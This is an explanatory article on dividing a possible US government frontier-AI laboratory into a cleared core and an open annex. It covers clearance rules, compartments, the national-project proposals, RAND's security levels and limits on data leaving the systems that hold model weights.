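# Splitting a government AI laboratory into cleared and open parts

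## What a split laboratory is

A split laboratory is a research organisation whose two parts follow different security rules. One part, the cleared core, holds the most sensitive material and admits only people whom the government has investigated and approved. The other, the open annex, employs uncleared or foreign researchers on work they may publish or share. Some proposals for a national artificial intelligence (AI) programme would use this arrangement to develop frontier models, which are among the most generally capable AI models at a given time.

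As of December 2026, the United States has no government laboratory of this kind, and private companies build its frontier models. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches people at all cognitive work. Whether such a project could keep some of its work open depends first on what the work is.

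### How developers make a frontier model

*The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training a small open model, explains that teams usually start with a design that already works, often another laboratory's, and look for changes worth making. A researcher might suggest changing the model's architecture (the arrangement of its computations), the mix of training text or the settings of the training procedure.

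Next, the team trains two small models, one with the change and one without, and keeps the change only if it helps. Intuition is a poor guide to which changes will help. Hugging Face reports that scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text. Small tests can also mislead, and some of the company's promising results did not hold at a larger scale.

This search takes most of the computing budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went to the final runs behind released models. Final runs took about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. Denain and Wu point out that a rival who learns what works could skip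 much of the search. If so, companies behind the frontier should put a larger share of their computing into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the size of the saving remains uncertain.

The large training run, or pre-training, comes next. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts. The model works through billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts the strength of its internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

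Post-training prepares the base model for use. Staff train it further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. This takes much more human labour than the large training run, but less computing. The same survey attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computing at the time of use, so a laboratory that guarded only its large training run would leave a good part of its advantage unprotected.

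Developers typically alternate between training and evaluating a model until it meets their specifications. In deployment, they connect the finished model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters or a web browser, and offer it to their own staff, customers or the public. In practice the steps overlap, and teams often return to one step because of what they learned in another.

Fully open projects show roughly how much material all this produces, because their developers publish what a frontier company would keep secret. The release that accompanies the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) includes saved copies of the model from six stages of training, along with the settings, data mixtures, code and evaluation procedures. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a larger model, adds internal logs and session records, which are easy to overlook but document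 how the team produced the model in more detail than the code does. These records could be worth nearly as much to a thief as the code, since they may show what went wrong and how the team fixed it.

| Step | What it leaves behind that someone could steal |
|---|---|
| Research ideas | Design notes, messages, plans, the researchers' own memories |
| Small experiments | Results (failures included), test code, rules for predicting what will work at scale |
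| Large training run | The base model and its saved copies, training code, settings, data mixture, logs |
| Later training | Further versions of the model, example data, methods for rewarding outputs |
| Evaluation | Test sets, scores, records of what the model can do and where it fails |
| Deployment | Working copies on the machines that run the model, methods for running it cheaply, the outputs themselves |

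### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Two kinds of asset in that table matter most to the design. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND is a research organisation whose five-level security scale many proposals borrow, and its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as the parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. Anyone with a copy can run the model at once or train it further for their own purposes. But weights are a very large file, which a laboratory can keep on a few servers while monitoring the routes in and out.

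Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers methods from every stage: architectures and data-cleaning techniques before and during the large training run, fine-tuning methods after it, and ways to run the finished model faster or get better answers from it. Its definition excludes model weights, raw datasets and anything already public.

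A stolen method gives the thief a better way to build future models, but not a working model, and the thief still needs the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

Methods are also much harder to protect than weights. A complete training pipeline has some natural protection because it may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but a short idea has none. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an insight as important as the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The study found no strong link between a secret's value and how easy it is to defend.

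### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

The American government's existing system for deciding who may see what information would apply to a government AI laboratory. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could cause. A clearance is the government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a given level.

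Clearance alone does not give someone access to classified information. *Executive Order 12968* (1995), printed in the Federal Register, also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the particular information, so even a cleared person sees only what the job requires. Before sharing information, the person who holds it must check both the recipient's eligibility and the recipient's need. An investigator decides on clearance every few years, but colleagues must decide on need-to-know every time someone asks for a file.

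A compartment further restricts information to people admitted by name, whatever clearance others hold. The closest legal form in the 2009 order is the special access program, which adds restrictions beyond those normal for the same level of classification. Unless the President authorises otherwise, only a handful of senior officials, who do not include laboratory directors, may create one. They must keep the number of programs to "an absolute minimum".

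The 2009 order also limits what the government may classify. The information must be owned by the government, made for it, or under its control, so a private company's training recipe does not become classified merely because it is valuable. The same recipe could qualify in a government laboratory. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security, which gives an open annex some legal basis.

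### Tiers, compartments and separate sites

A government AI laboratory can be divided in three ways, which people often conflate. Access tiers sort people by trust, and each tier determines which models, code, data and results a person may access. Compartments sort information by subject, so training methods might be in one and data preparation in another. A core and annex have separate buildings or computer networks.

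Tiers are meant to keep untrustworthy applicants away from sensitive work. Compartments limit how much is exposed if a trusted person becomes disloyal or loses a password. Separate networks stop an intruder who has broken into one part of the laboratory from reaching the other.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who prepares training data at a fictional company. Another team has found a recipe that cuts the cost of training. She needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data, because her team is deciding what to collect next.

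With no barriers, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop. With formal compartments, the recipe is in one codenamed ALPINE, while she belongs to another, SUMMIT. A researcher in ALPINE writes a summary that answers her question but omits the techniques, and sends it through a monitored channel that logs the transfer. In the strictest version, the teams work in separate facilities with no shared network, and she does not know who works in ALPINE. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and it reaches her on removable media under a rule that two people must be present.

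The answer would be the same if Dr. Chen had held a Top Secret clearance throughout. She would be as trustworthy as anyone in ALPINE but would still be outside it.

RAND's story does not cover this case, but if the woman in it lost her clearance and moved to the annex, she could still use the laboratory's best model. The weights would stay on a server in the core, and she would send requests and read replies through an interface, much as the public uses a commercial chatbot. That would be enough for a good deal of research. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not need direct read access to the weights of the full frontier model (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, 2025).

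The arrangement still leaks capabilities, because a rival can train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one from its outputs, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. Nevo added that he knew of no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. An annex on a closed network with a few hundred known users would be far less risky than a public product, but its designers would still have to monitor how much each user requests.

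### Citizenship, country of birth and clearance

In proposals to keep "foreign" researchers out of the core, the word can refer to at least three things that the law treats differently: citizenship, national origin and foreign ties. Executive Order 12968, in its 1995 text, generally reserves clearance for United States citizens and states that the government does not discriminate by national origin in granting access. A citizen born in Shanghai is therefore eligible on the same terms as one born in Chicago. Either may fail the investigation, for example over conflicting allegiances or exposure to coercion.

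Under the order, an agency with compelling reasons can still give a non-citizen employee with special expertise limited access for a specific project. The employee may see nothing more sensitive than the United States would release to his or her own country, and investigators must be able to cover the previous ten years of the person's life. The exception is narrow, and probably more so for a Chinese citizen.

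The categories are easy to confuse. The AI Frontiers article, for example, warns that background checks might be impossible for many of the people such a project would want, because nearly half of top-tier researchers are "originally from China". The figures behind that claim record where researchers took their first degrees, not how many have since become American citizens or how many would pass an investigation. The warning may well be right, but these figures are not enough to establish it. The distinction matters because a ban on foreign-born staff would exclude citizens whom the government has already cleared, while a test of citizenship alone would admit people whom nobody has investigated.

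### The two costs

Designers face a trade-off wherever they draw the lines. Wider access makes theft easier, because every additional person or laptop that holds a secret is another place to steal it from. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees.

If access is too narrow, research slows down or gets worse. Hugging Face says that iteration speed is what consistently sets successful training teams apart, and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. This is practitioners' judgement, based partly on small models, and it doesn't estimate how much delay a compartment would cause. Dr. Chen's case shows how a compartment can both delay research and make it worse. She has to wait for her summary, and the people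 who write it have to guess which details matter to her. If they guess wrong, she may collect the wrong data without ever finding out why.

RAND's twenty experts agreed that protecting algorithmic secrets requires compartments. They disagreed sharply about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Neither side generally denied the need for security or the losses it would cause, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth those losses in a particular organisation.

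## What the proposals ask for and what they leave open

Advocates of a national AI project have written at length about why the United States needs one, but much less about who would work in it. The best-known proposal, from a commission that advises Congress, has no access rules. Three others have such rules and differ mainly in how they treat foreign researchers and whether anything stays open while the work is under way.

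### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for American security. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved in November 2024, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners used AGI to mean systems that match or beat people in every kind of thinking.

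They suggested that Congress provide the money and let the executive branch sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also suggested that the defence secretary give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the top grade in the government's system for ranking defence orders. Manufacturers must put DX-rated orders ahead of lower-rated and ordinary ones, so scarce chips or electrical transformers would go to the project first.

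Both steps are ways to buy things quickly. The recommendation does not cover clearances, compartments, foreign staff or an open part. Elsewhere in the same list, the commissioners did address access by asking Congress to consider requiring prior approval for Chinese involvement in biotechnology companies operating in the United States, including in research, but they proposed nothing similar for AI.

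Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the AGI idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the project would need contracts with AI companies, but added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch." He said the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry.

Access would still depend a good deal on contracts. If the work stayed inside the companies, the people now doing it, including foreign researchers, would stay too, unless the government required clearances in the contract. Defence contractors already work under such requirements. An AI company that accepted one partway through a project would have to decide what to do with every employee who couldn't get clearance, which is the problem an open annex is meant to solve.

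In 2025, the Commission's leading recommendation changed to a consolidated federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. That year's report also urged a large initiative on quantum technology and mentioned AI alongside it, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

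The USCC staff paper *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is about China's open models, which anyone can download. It argues that these models need less computing to deploy and that Chinese factories gain valuable data by using them. Controls on training chips might therefore succeed and still leave China with an industrial advantage. If so, a secret laboratory would protect only part of the American lead, because it would guard how models are made but would not affect how widely China uses its own models.

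Kuiken and Randall Schriver had defended the AGI project together in the Axios interview. By the time the USCC published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on 18 November, Schriver was the commission's chair and Kuiken its vice chair. One chapter of the report covers China's attempt to control the AI industry "from Wafer to Weights".

### Who would work there

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, wants the tightest entry rules. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he estimates that thousands of people across the leading companies could access the most important secrets, with almost no background checks. He would put all research staff in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. AI Frontiers describes SCIFs as having thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and zones where staff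 may not wear even a fitness tracker.

Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, researchers would need clearances, take regular integrity tests, and accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Inside the building there would be "rigid information siloing", and several people would have to approve any code before it could run. Taken literally, the approval rule would cover even the small experiments that developers run constantly, which is hard to reconcile with the project's aim of getting there first.

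He thinks secrecy is possible because few people would be involved. In *IV. The Project*, another chapter of the series, he writes that a few hundred researchers would form the core team. Only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, although more will know the general idea. He compares AI laboratories with quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret even though an hour's conversation could give away a profitable one. The comparison gives his argument limited support, because a trading firm defends itself mostly against competitors, while he expects the AI project to face the full effort of Chinese intelligence.

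Aschenbrenner gives no rule on citizenship, but he wants a close alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact by which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would include Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea because of their place in the chip supply chain, and the NATO countries for their industry. That suggests some foreign nationals would work in or near the core. He doesn't say whether a DeepMind researcher would move to the American site or work from a British one with the same secrets, and the two arrangements would need quite different security.

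Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI are more direct about foreign staff in *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, from special forces veterans to AI researchers. They would require a clearance for everyone on the project, and they say it must also find a way to hire the best people from abroad. An unnamed senior researcher at one leading company told them that well over half of frontier researchers are foreign-born and that many are Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression, but it explains why they don't propose hiring only Americans.

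They would expand Limited Access Authorization "aggressively". National laboratories use this arrangement to employ non-citizens, under a narrow exception in Executive Order 12968. Issuing more authorisations wouldn't raise the order's limit on what each employee may see, which depends on the employee's country. A British researcher might get access to much of the core under an agreement with the British government, while a Chinese researcher could get almost none.

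Harris and Harris also want faster and better vetting for everyone. National security professionals told them that the ordinary Top Secret process takes too long and misses useful evidence, such as public online records and the location data that advertisers collect. Private firms could do the checks instead, and an executive order could certify the results, link them to access, and protect companies that hire or dismiss people because of them. Harris and Harris say explicitly that private vetting could replace a government clearance for data-centre workers. "Cleared" would then include people the government had never investigated, who could not receive classified information under the present rules.

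The threat they describe isn't limited to foreign citizens either. Former officials told them that Chinese intelligence pressures people, including some American citizens of Chinese origin, through relatives and property in China. They therefore recommend checking family locations and travel histories. An investigator may lawfully weigh such foreign ties, but a programme that didn't carefully distinguish them from ancestry would end up screening by ancestry. They expect "constitutional roadblocks".

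Harris and Harris acknowledge that a project would face hard choices about talented researchers who fail vetting. They say that executive powers could help, but they redact the details. This is the most interesting gap in the document for the design of an annex, because people who fail vetting, or are still waiting for it, are the most likely to work there.

### What would close and what would stay open

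Samuel Hammond starts from the work instead of the worker. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), he sorts AI projects into three grades, borrowing the idea from the safety levels of biology laboratories:

- Green covers products and low-risk research based on existing models. Companies would carry on as before.
- Orange covers models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when he wrote. Developers would tell the government their plans in confidence, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the weights closed.
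- Red covers high-risk research, which he likens to making a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The largest training runs would fall here, and companies could carry them out only in secured data centres that the government owns.

The government would build data centres around the country. Some would be top secret and reserved for Red projects. The others would be used mainly for interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Academics and other outside scientists would get facilities to examine models like GPT-4. These would build on the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models.

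This proposal in effect splits the laboratory into a closed part, which carries out the most dangerous training runs, and an open part with its own research subject. It is the only one of these proposals in which outsiders do research alongside the secret programme rather than receive its products later.

Hammond's open part, however, needs access to the model's inner workings, which the other proposals would restrict. Interpretability researchers have to look inside the model, so the question-and-answer access that would satisfy many annex staff isn't enough for them. Hammond was prepared to show outsiders the inner workings of a frontier model, since GPT-4 was at the frontier in May 2023. Giving them an older model would be much safer, but they might then spend years explaining behaviour that the newest models no longer show.

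A project's grade could also change under Hammond's proposal. He suggests using the amount of computing in a training run as a simple test for Orange and Red, and notes that the threshold might have to fall when someone discovers a more efficient way to train. A team could therefore begin a project in the open and have it become secret because of a discovery made elsewhere. Hammond assumes that participating companies would have clearance for Red projects but gives no rules for individuals. An uncleared team member would presumably have to leave the project but would still know whatever they had already learned.

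Aschenbrenner leaves much less open. *Situational Awareness* lists "a public cloud with a few hundred million in compute for academics" among well-meant policies that, in his view, misjudge what kind of problem advanced AI is. He also calls academia "surprisingly irrelevant" to frontier progress. If he is right, the core would lose little by excluding university researchers but would also gain little from an annex full of them. The case for an annex would then depend more on recruitment, outside scrutiny or the education of future staff than on the papers it produced.

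He does expect openness later. He thinks companies in the national project would develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing used technology from its military bombers in the 707 airliner. Models a couple of years behind the frontier could still be open to everyone, and a wider group of countries would receive peaceful benefits in return for giving up their own projects to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

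Harris and Harris call their version an "offramp", which would bring capabilities developed in secret to market. If the project could sell a model securely, the private investors who funded the work would share the profits. They also list universities and outside evaluators among the partners that a project would need, but they don't set terms for either. Because the offramp only releases finished work, it wouldn't help a foreign doctoral student who wanted to study the next model during its development.

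### Who would decide

The three fuller plans all give companies a large part. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government, with a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and the Senate would confirm the most important officials. He concedes that this would involve private companies more than is usual for such a powerful weapon, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a complete one.

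Hammond's proposal would compel companies to take part. Officials from the Energy Department or another civilian agency would oversee the venture. Companies would help negotiate the boundaries between Green, Orange and Red, with expert advice, and so would help decide which of their own projects became secret.

Harris and Harris also favour the Energy Department, because it already knows about supercomputers, infrastructure and the control of nuclear materials. But most of the energy, defence and security specialists they spoke to, including some inside the government, doubted that it would run such a project well day to day. They would limit officials to supervising the project in general and closely monitoring its security, its chain of command and the control of its AI systems.

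No plan specifies who would carry out the boundary review, the check on what passes between core and annex. The reviewer would make many small decisions every week, such as whether a chart could go in a conference paper or a summary could go to an uncleared colleague. The plans cover in far more detail who would control a finished superintelligence, although a badly run boundary could slow the project long before then.

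| Proposal | Who works in the core | What closes | What stays open | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC, 2024 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Executive branch, through contracts with companies |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | A few hundred cleared researchers at a secure site | Weights, methods, training and running of models | Older models; civilian uses later | Joint venture of companies and government |
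| Harris and Harris, 2025 | Cleared staff, with more foreign hires under limited access | Weights, methods and the sites where people develop them | Products that the project can release safely | Companies run it; Energy Department probably supervises |
| Foundation for American Innovation, 2023 | Participating companies with clearance for Red work | Red projects; weights of Orange models | Green projects; data centres for outside scientists | Companies, under Energy Department or other civilian officials |

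### The case against one central project

Critics object to the whole enterprise as well as its details. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or government ownership, and that AI is only the latest. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't settle whether AI is an exception. Advocates think it is, because they expect AI to decide wars. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

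The two sides are closer than one might expect on how well the government can run things. Aschenbrenner says he would almost never support heavy government involvement in an industry, and recalls that official slowness may have delayed the atomic bomb by a year. But he argues that companies are worse placed. An unnamed security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. Most of his case for centralising depends on this estimate, which nobody can check.

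A second drawback is delay. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a capable state would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". Aschenbrenner answers that if security slowed American laboratories by 10%, they would keep 90% of their progress as a national advantage, whereas without security they would keep none, because China would steal everything.

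The 10% is an illustration, and the conclusion changes with the numbers. Aschenbrenner's comparison assumes that security reduces theft from everything to nothing. If an open laboratory instead makes 100 advances and loses 60 of them to a rival, it keeps 40 to itself. A secured laboratory that works at half the speed and loses 30% of its advances makes 50 and keeps 35. The country is then worse off by this measure, even though security has halved the share stolen. At three-quarters of the open laboratory's speed, the secured one would keep about 52, and the country would be better off. These figures are invented, as Aschenbrenner's are, but the choice depends on the real ones: how much theft the security measures prevent and how much they slow the work.

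His argument about incentives is better. A company that slows itself down for the sake of security may lose to competitors that don't, so each waits for the others even though the country would gain if all of them acted. A rule that bound every company would solve this without requiring them to merge. His advice to tighten security gradually, instead of all at once in a crisis, wouldn't require a merger either. Harris and Harris likewise say that existing laboratories need excellent security whether or not a national project goes ahead.

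Putting everything in one place also makes it a target. Experts in intelligence, energy and computing hardware all told Harris and Harris that a project of this size could not hide its electricity use. China would know about it, and would probably speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort. If saboteurs destroyed the secure data centre, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure one, where theft would be easier. Harris and Harris reply that China is already racing, and that a private company on the verge of superintelligence would attract the same attacks with weaker defences.

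The last objection concerns power. Harris and Harris themselves warn that a political appointee in charge of such a project might hold more power than any leader in history. Aschenbrenner answers that the alternative is a company executive with the same power, and that courts, elections and the constitution have restrained governments for centuries, while one AI company's special governance failed its first test. That answer would not reassure someone who wanted several competing laboratories so that nobody had a monopoly. Hastings-Woodhouse instead looks for safety features that would reduce a central project's risks.

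### The position in December 2026

The government has set up committees and bought access to AI, but has not begun to build a laboratory. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, requires the defence secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. Its members include the deputy secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, who have other full-time jobs. The committee is meant to steer policy on advanced AI and has no research staff to divide into cleared and uncleared.

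In May 2026 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Under these agreements, private companies still develop the models, and the secrecy begins afterward, when people with clearances use them on secret material. This arrangement is much cheaper than a national laboratory and probably easier to agree on, but it does nothing to prevent the thefts from the companies that worry Aschenbrenner and the Harrises.

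On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that coordinates federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

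The force's announced duties are to keep the United States ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests, and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. A week earlier, the heads of AI companies had visited the White House and, according to Trump, signed a voluntary accord under which they would largely police themselves. Such an accord is nearly the opposite of a merger under government control. Nothing in the announcement suggests a secret programme, though having an intelligence chief lead the force might make one easier to start later.

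People outside government still disagree about what should come next. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. He objects to who owns the technology, and a public takeover on those grounds might well bring demands for more openness than Aschenbrenner would tolerate. On 2 December, RealClearPolitics published Frances Townsend's *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), about what the task force should do with its opportunity.

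The open side has made more practical progress. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for the National AI Research Resource, the programme that Hammond had wanted to build on. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, says the centre will coordinate researchers' access to computing power, data and models. He also cites a Stanford finding that companies produced more than 90% of the notable advanced models of 2025. University researchers who want to study the most advanced models therefore still depend on what those companies choose to share.

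## Choosing what to keep in the core

Most of the fuller proposals would close off both weights and training methods, but a laboratory produces much else. The annex has nothing to work on if the core keeps everything, but a rival can still learn how to train its own model if the core keeps only the finished weights. The designer therefore has to decide where each asset belongs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND suggest looking at traits that affect how easily a secret leaks and how much it is worth to a thief. A secret leaks more easily if it is short and simple, if many people need it, if it exists in many places, or if outsiders can work it out from the finished product. It is worth more to a thief if it also works on other models and stays useful for a long time. It stops being useful when something better replaces it or somebody else makes the same discovery, which can take anything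 from weeks to years. The RAND team deliberately doesn't score particular assets, so the lifetimes and staff numbers here are rough judgements.

| Asset | What a thief gains | How long it stays valuable | How easily it leaks | Who needs it daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | A working model at once | Months as a lead; longer if the model has a dangerous ability | With difficulty: the file is huge | Tens of people directly; most staff need only the model's answers |
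| Intermediate copies | A nearly finished model | Months | With difficulty, unless stray copies exist | The training teams |
| Training code | A working pipeline | Months to years | Fairly easily: a few megabytes | Most engineers |
| Hyperparameters (settings that staff choose before a run) | Fewer failed runs | Weeks to months | Easily: they fit on a page | The training teams and many researchers |
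| Data recipes | A better model from similar data | Months to years | Easily | The data and training teams |
| Results of small experiments | Dead ends to skip | Weeks for one result; longer for a full archive | Easily one at a time | Nearly every researcher |
| Evaluations on weapons and hacking | Knowledge of what is possible, and sometimes how to do it | As long as the danger lasts | Easily | Evaluators, safety staff, senior managers |
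| Chip and cluster designs | Cheaper training, and weak points to attack | Years | Fairly easily: suppliers have them too | Hardware engineers |
| Research plans | A guide to where to look | Until results appear | Very easily: one conversation is enough | Managers and team leaders |

Intermediate copies need the same protection as the finished model. A copy saved late in training may be almost as capable, and one saved before post-training has not yet learned to refuse dangerous requests. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) warns that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence.

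The most valuable part of a model's settings and data is often small. A rule for choosing hyperparameters at any scale would improve every later model, while a list of them suits only one model on one cluster, so a laboratory could give the annex an old model's settings and keep the rule in the core. Raw training data is bulky (RAND mentions a rumour of more than 10 terabytes for GPT-4), but developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it, so a rival can collect its own. The core should keep the recipe for filtering and mixing the data, which might take up a page or two.

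Hardware designs would help someone attack the laboratory's systems as well as copy them. AI Frontiers describes specialists who could learn about a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions, while colleagues tampered with equipment before it arrived. Both groups could use a cluster plan to work out where to start. The laboratory can't keep all of its hardware design information secret, because much of it belongs to chip companies whose staff the laboratory doesn't vet.

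### RAND's five security levels

After deciding that something is secret, the designer has to decide which attackers to protect it from. RAND's scale matches each level of protection to the kind of attack it should probably stop and gives a rough figure for the attacker's resources.

| Level | Attack | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
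| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure |
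| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of what is public |

The most capable states can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. An asset therefore needs SL5 only if a major power would make stealing it one of its few top priorities. RAND's Sella Nevo applied this test to a national AI project, saying it would need SL5 only if it were so strategic that keeping out a state's top-priority operations was critical. AI Frontiers first reported him as saying that any such project would need SL5, and later corrected the article.

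Another reason to use the top level sparingly is that it is hard to reach. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Even an SL5 system is only one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, though she noted that none of them says so publicly.

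A laboratory doesn't have to protect everything to the same level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organisation that holds its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 rules would affect only the small groups who work directly on frontier models. A small core and a large annex therefore suit weights quite well, but they suit methods much less well because RAND, in its later study, expects the highest levels to interfere more with daily work when the secret is a method than when it is a file.

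### Why slow connections protect weights but not ideas

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second would send it in about 4.4 hours. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 185 days, which would give a monitoring team much longer to notice the transfer.

RAND proposes connections that are much slower still. In one arrangement, approved researchers may run any code on a server that holds the weights, but the server can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. The table compares what different assets would need.

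| Asset | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days | About 570 years |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 hours | 46 days | About 140 years |
| A quarter of the compressed weights | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 12 days | About 36 years |
| 50,000 lines of training code | About 2 megabytes | Under a second | 16 seconds | 5 hours |
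| An idea in one sentence | About 120 bytes | Under a second | Under a second | About a second |

RAND warns that a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy of the weights. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter still works fairly well. In a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parts for each request, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises designers to assume the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size.

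RAND recommends letting no more than 50 gigabytes leave an isolated SL5 network each month. At that rate, a compressed copy of the trillion-parameter model would get out in ten months, so for a model of this size the limit has to be combined with human review of each transfer, which RAND also recommends.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Anthropic has since tried them. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* (2025) describes early limits on data leaving the systems that hold the company's model weights. The company expected to eventually make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

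*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that the limits work only while the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. A model that does research around the clock could produce a great deal of text, so the standard suggests reducing it inside the protected area, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer. RAND adds that the limits may stop working altogether if small models become dangerous.

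Limiting the speed of the connection does little to protect methods. A connection so slow that the weights would take centuries to transfer could still transfer the training code in an afternoon. A researcher who remembers the sentence that explains a key method can disclose it without using the connection.

### Weights or methods

People who agree that a model's weights and architecture both need protection still disagree about which matters more. RAND put weights first in 2024 because they combine everything that went into training (computing, data and methods), so whoever steals them can skip all of it. RAND also considered weights easier to defend than an architecture, which many more people have to know.

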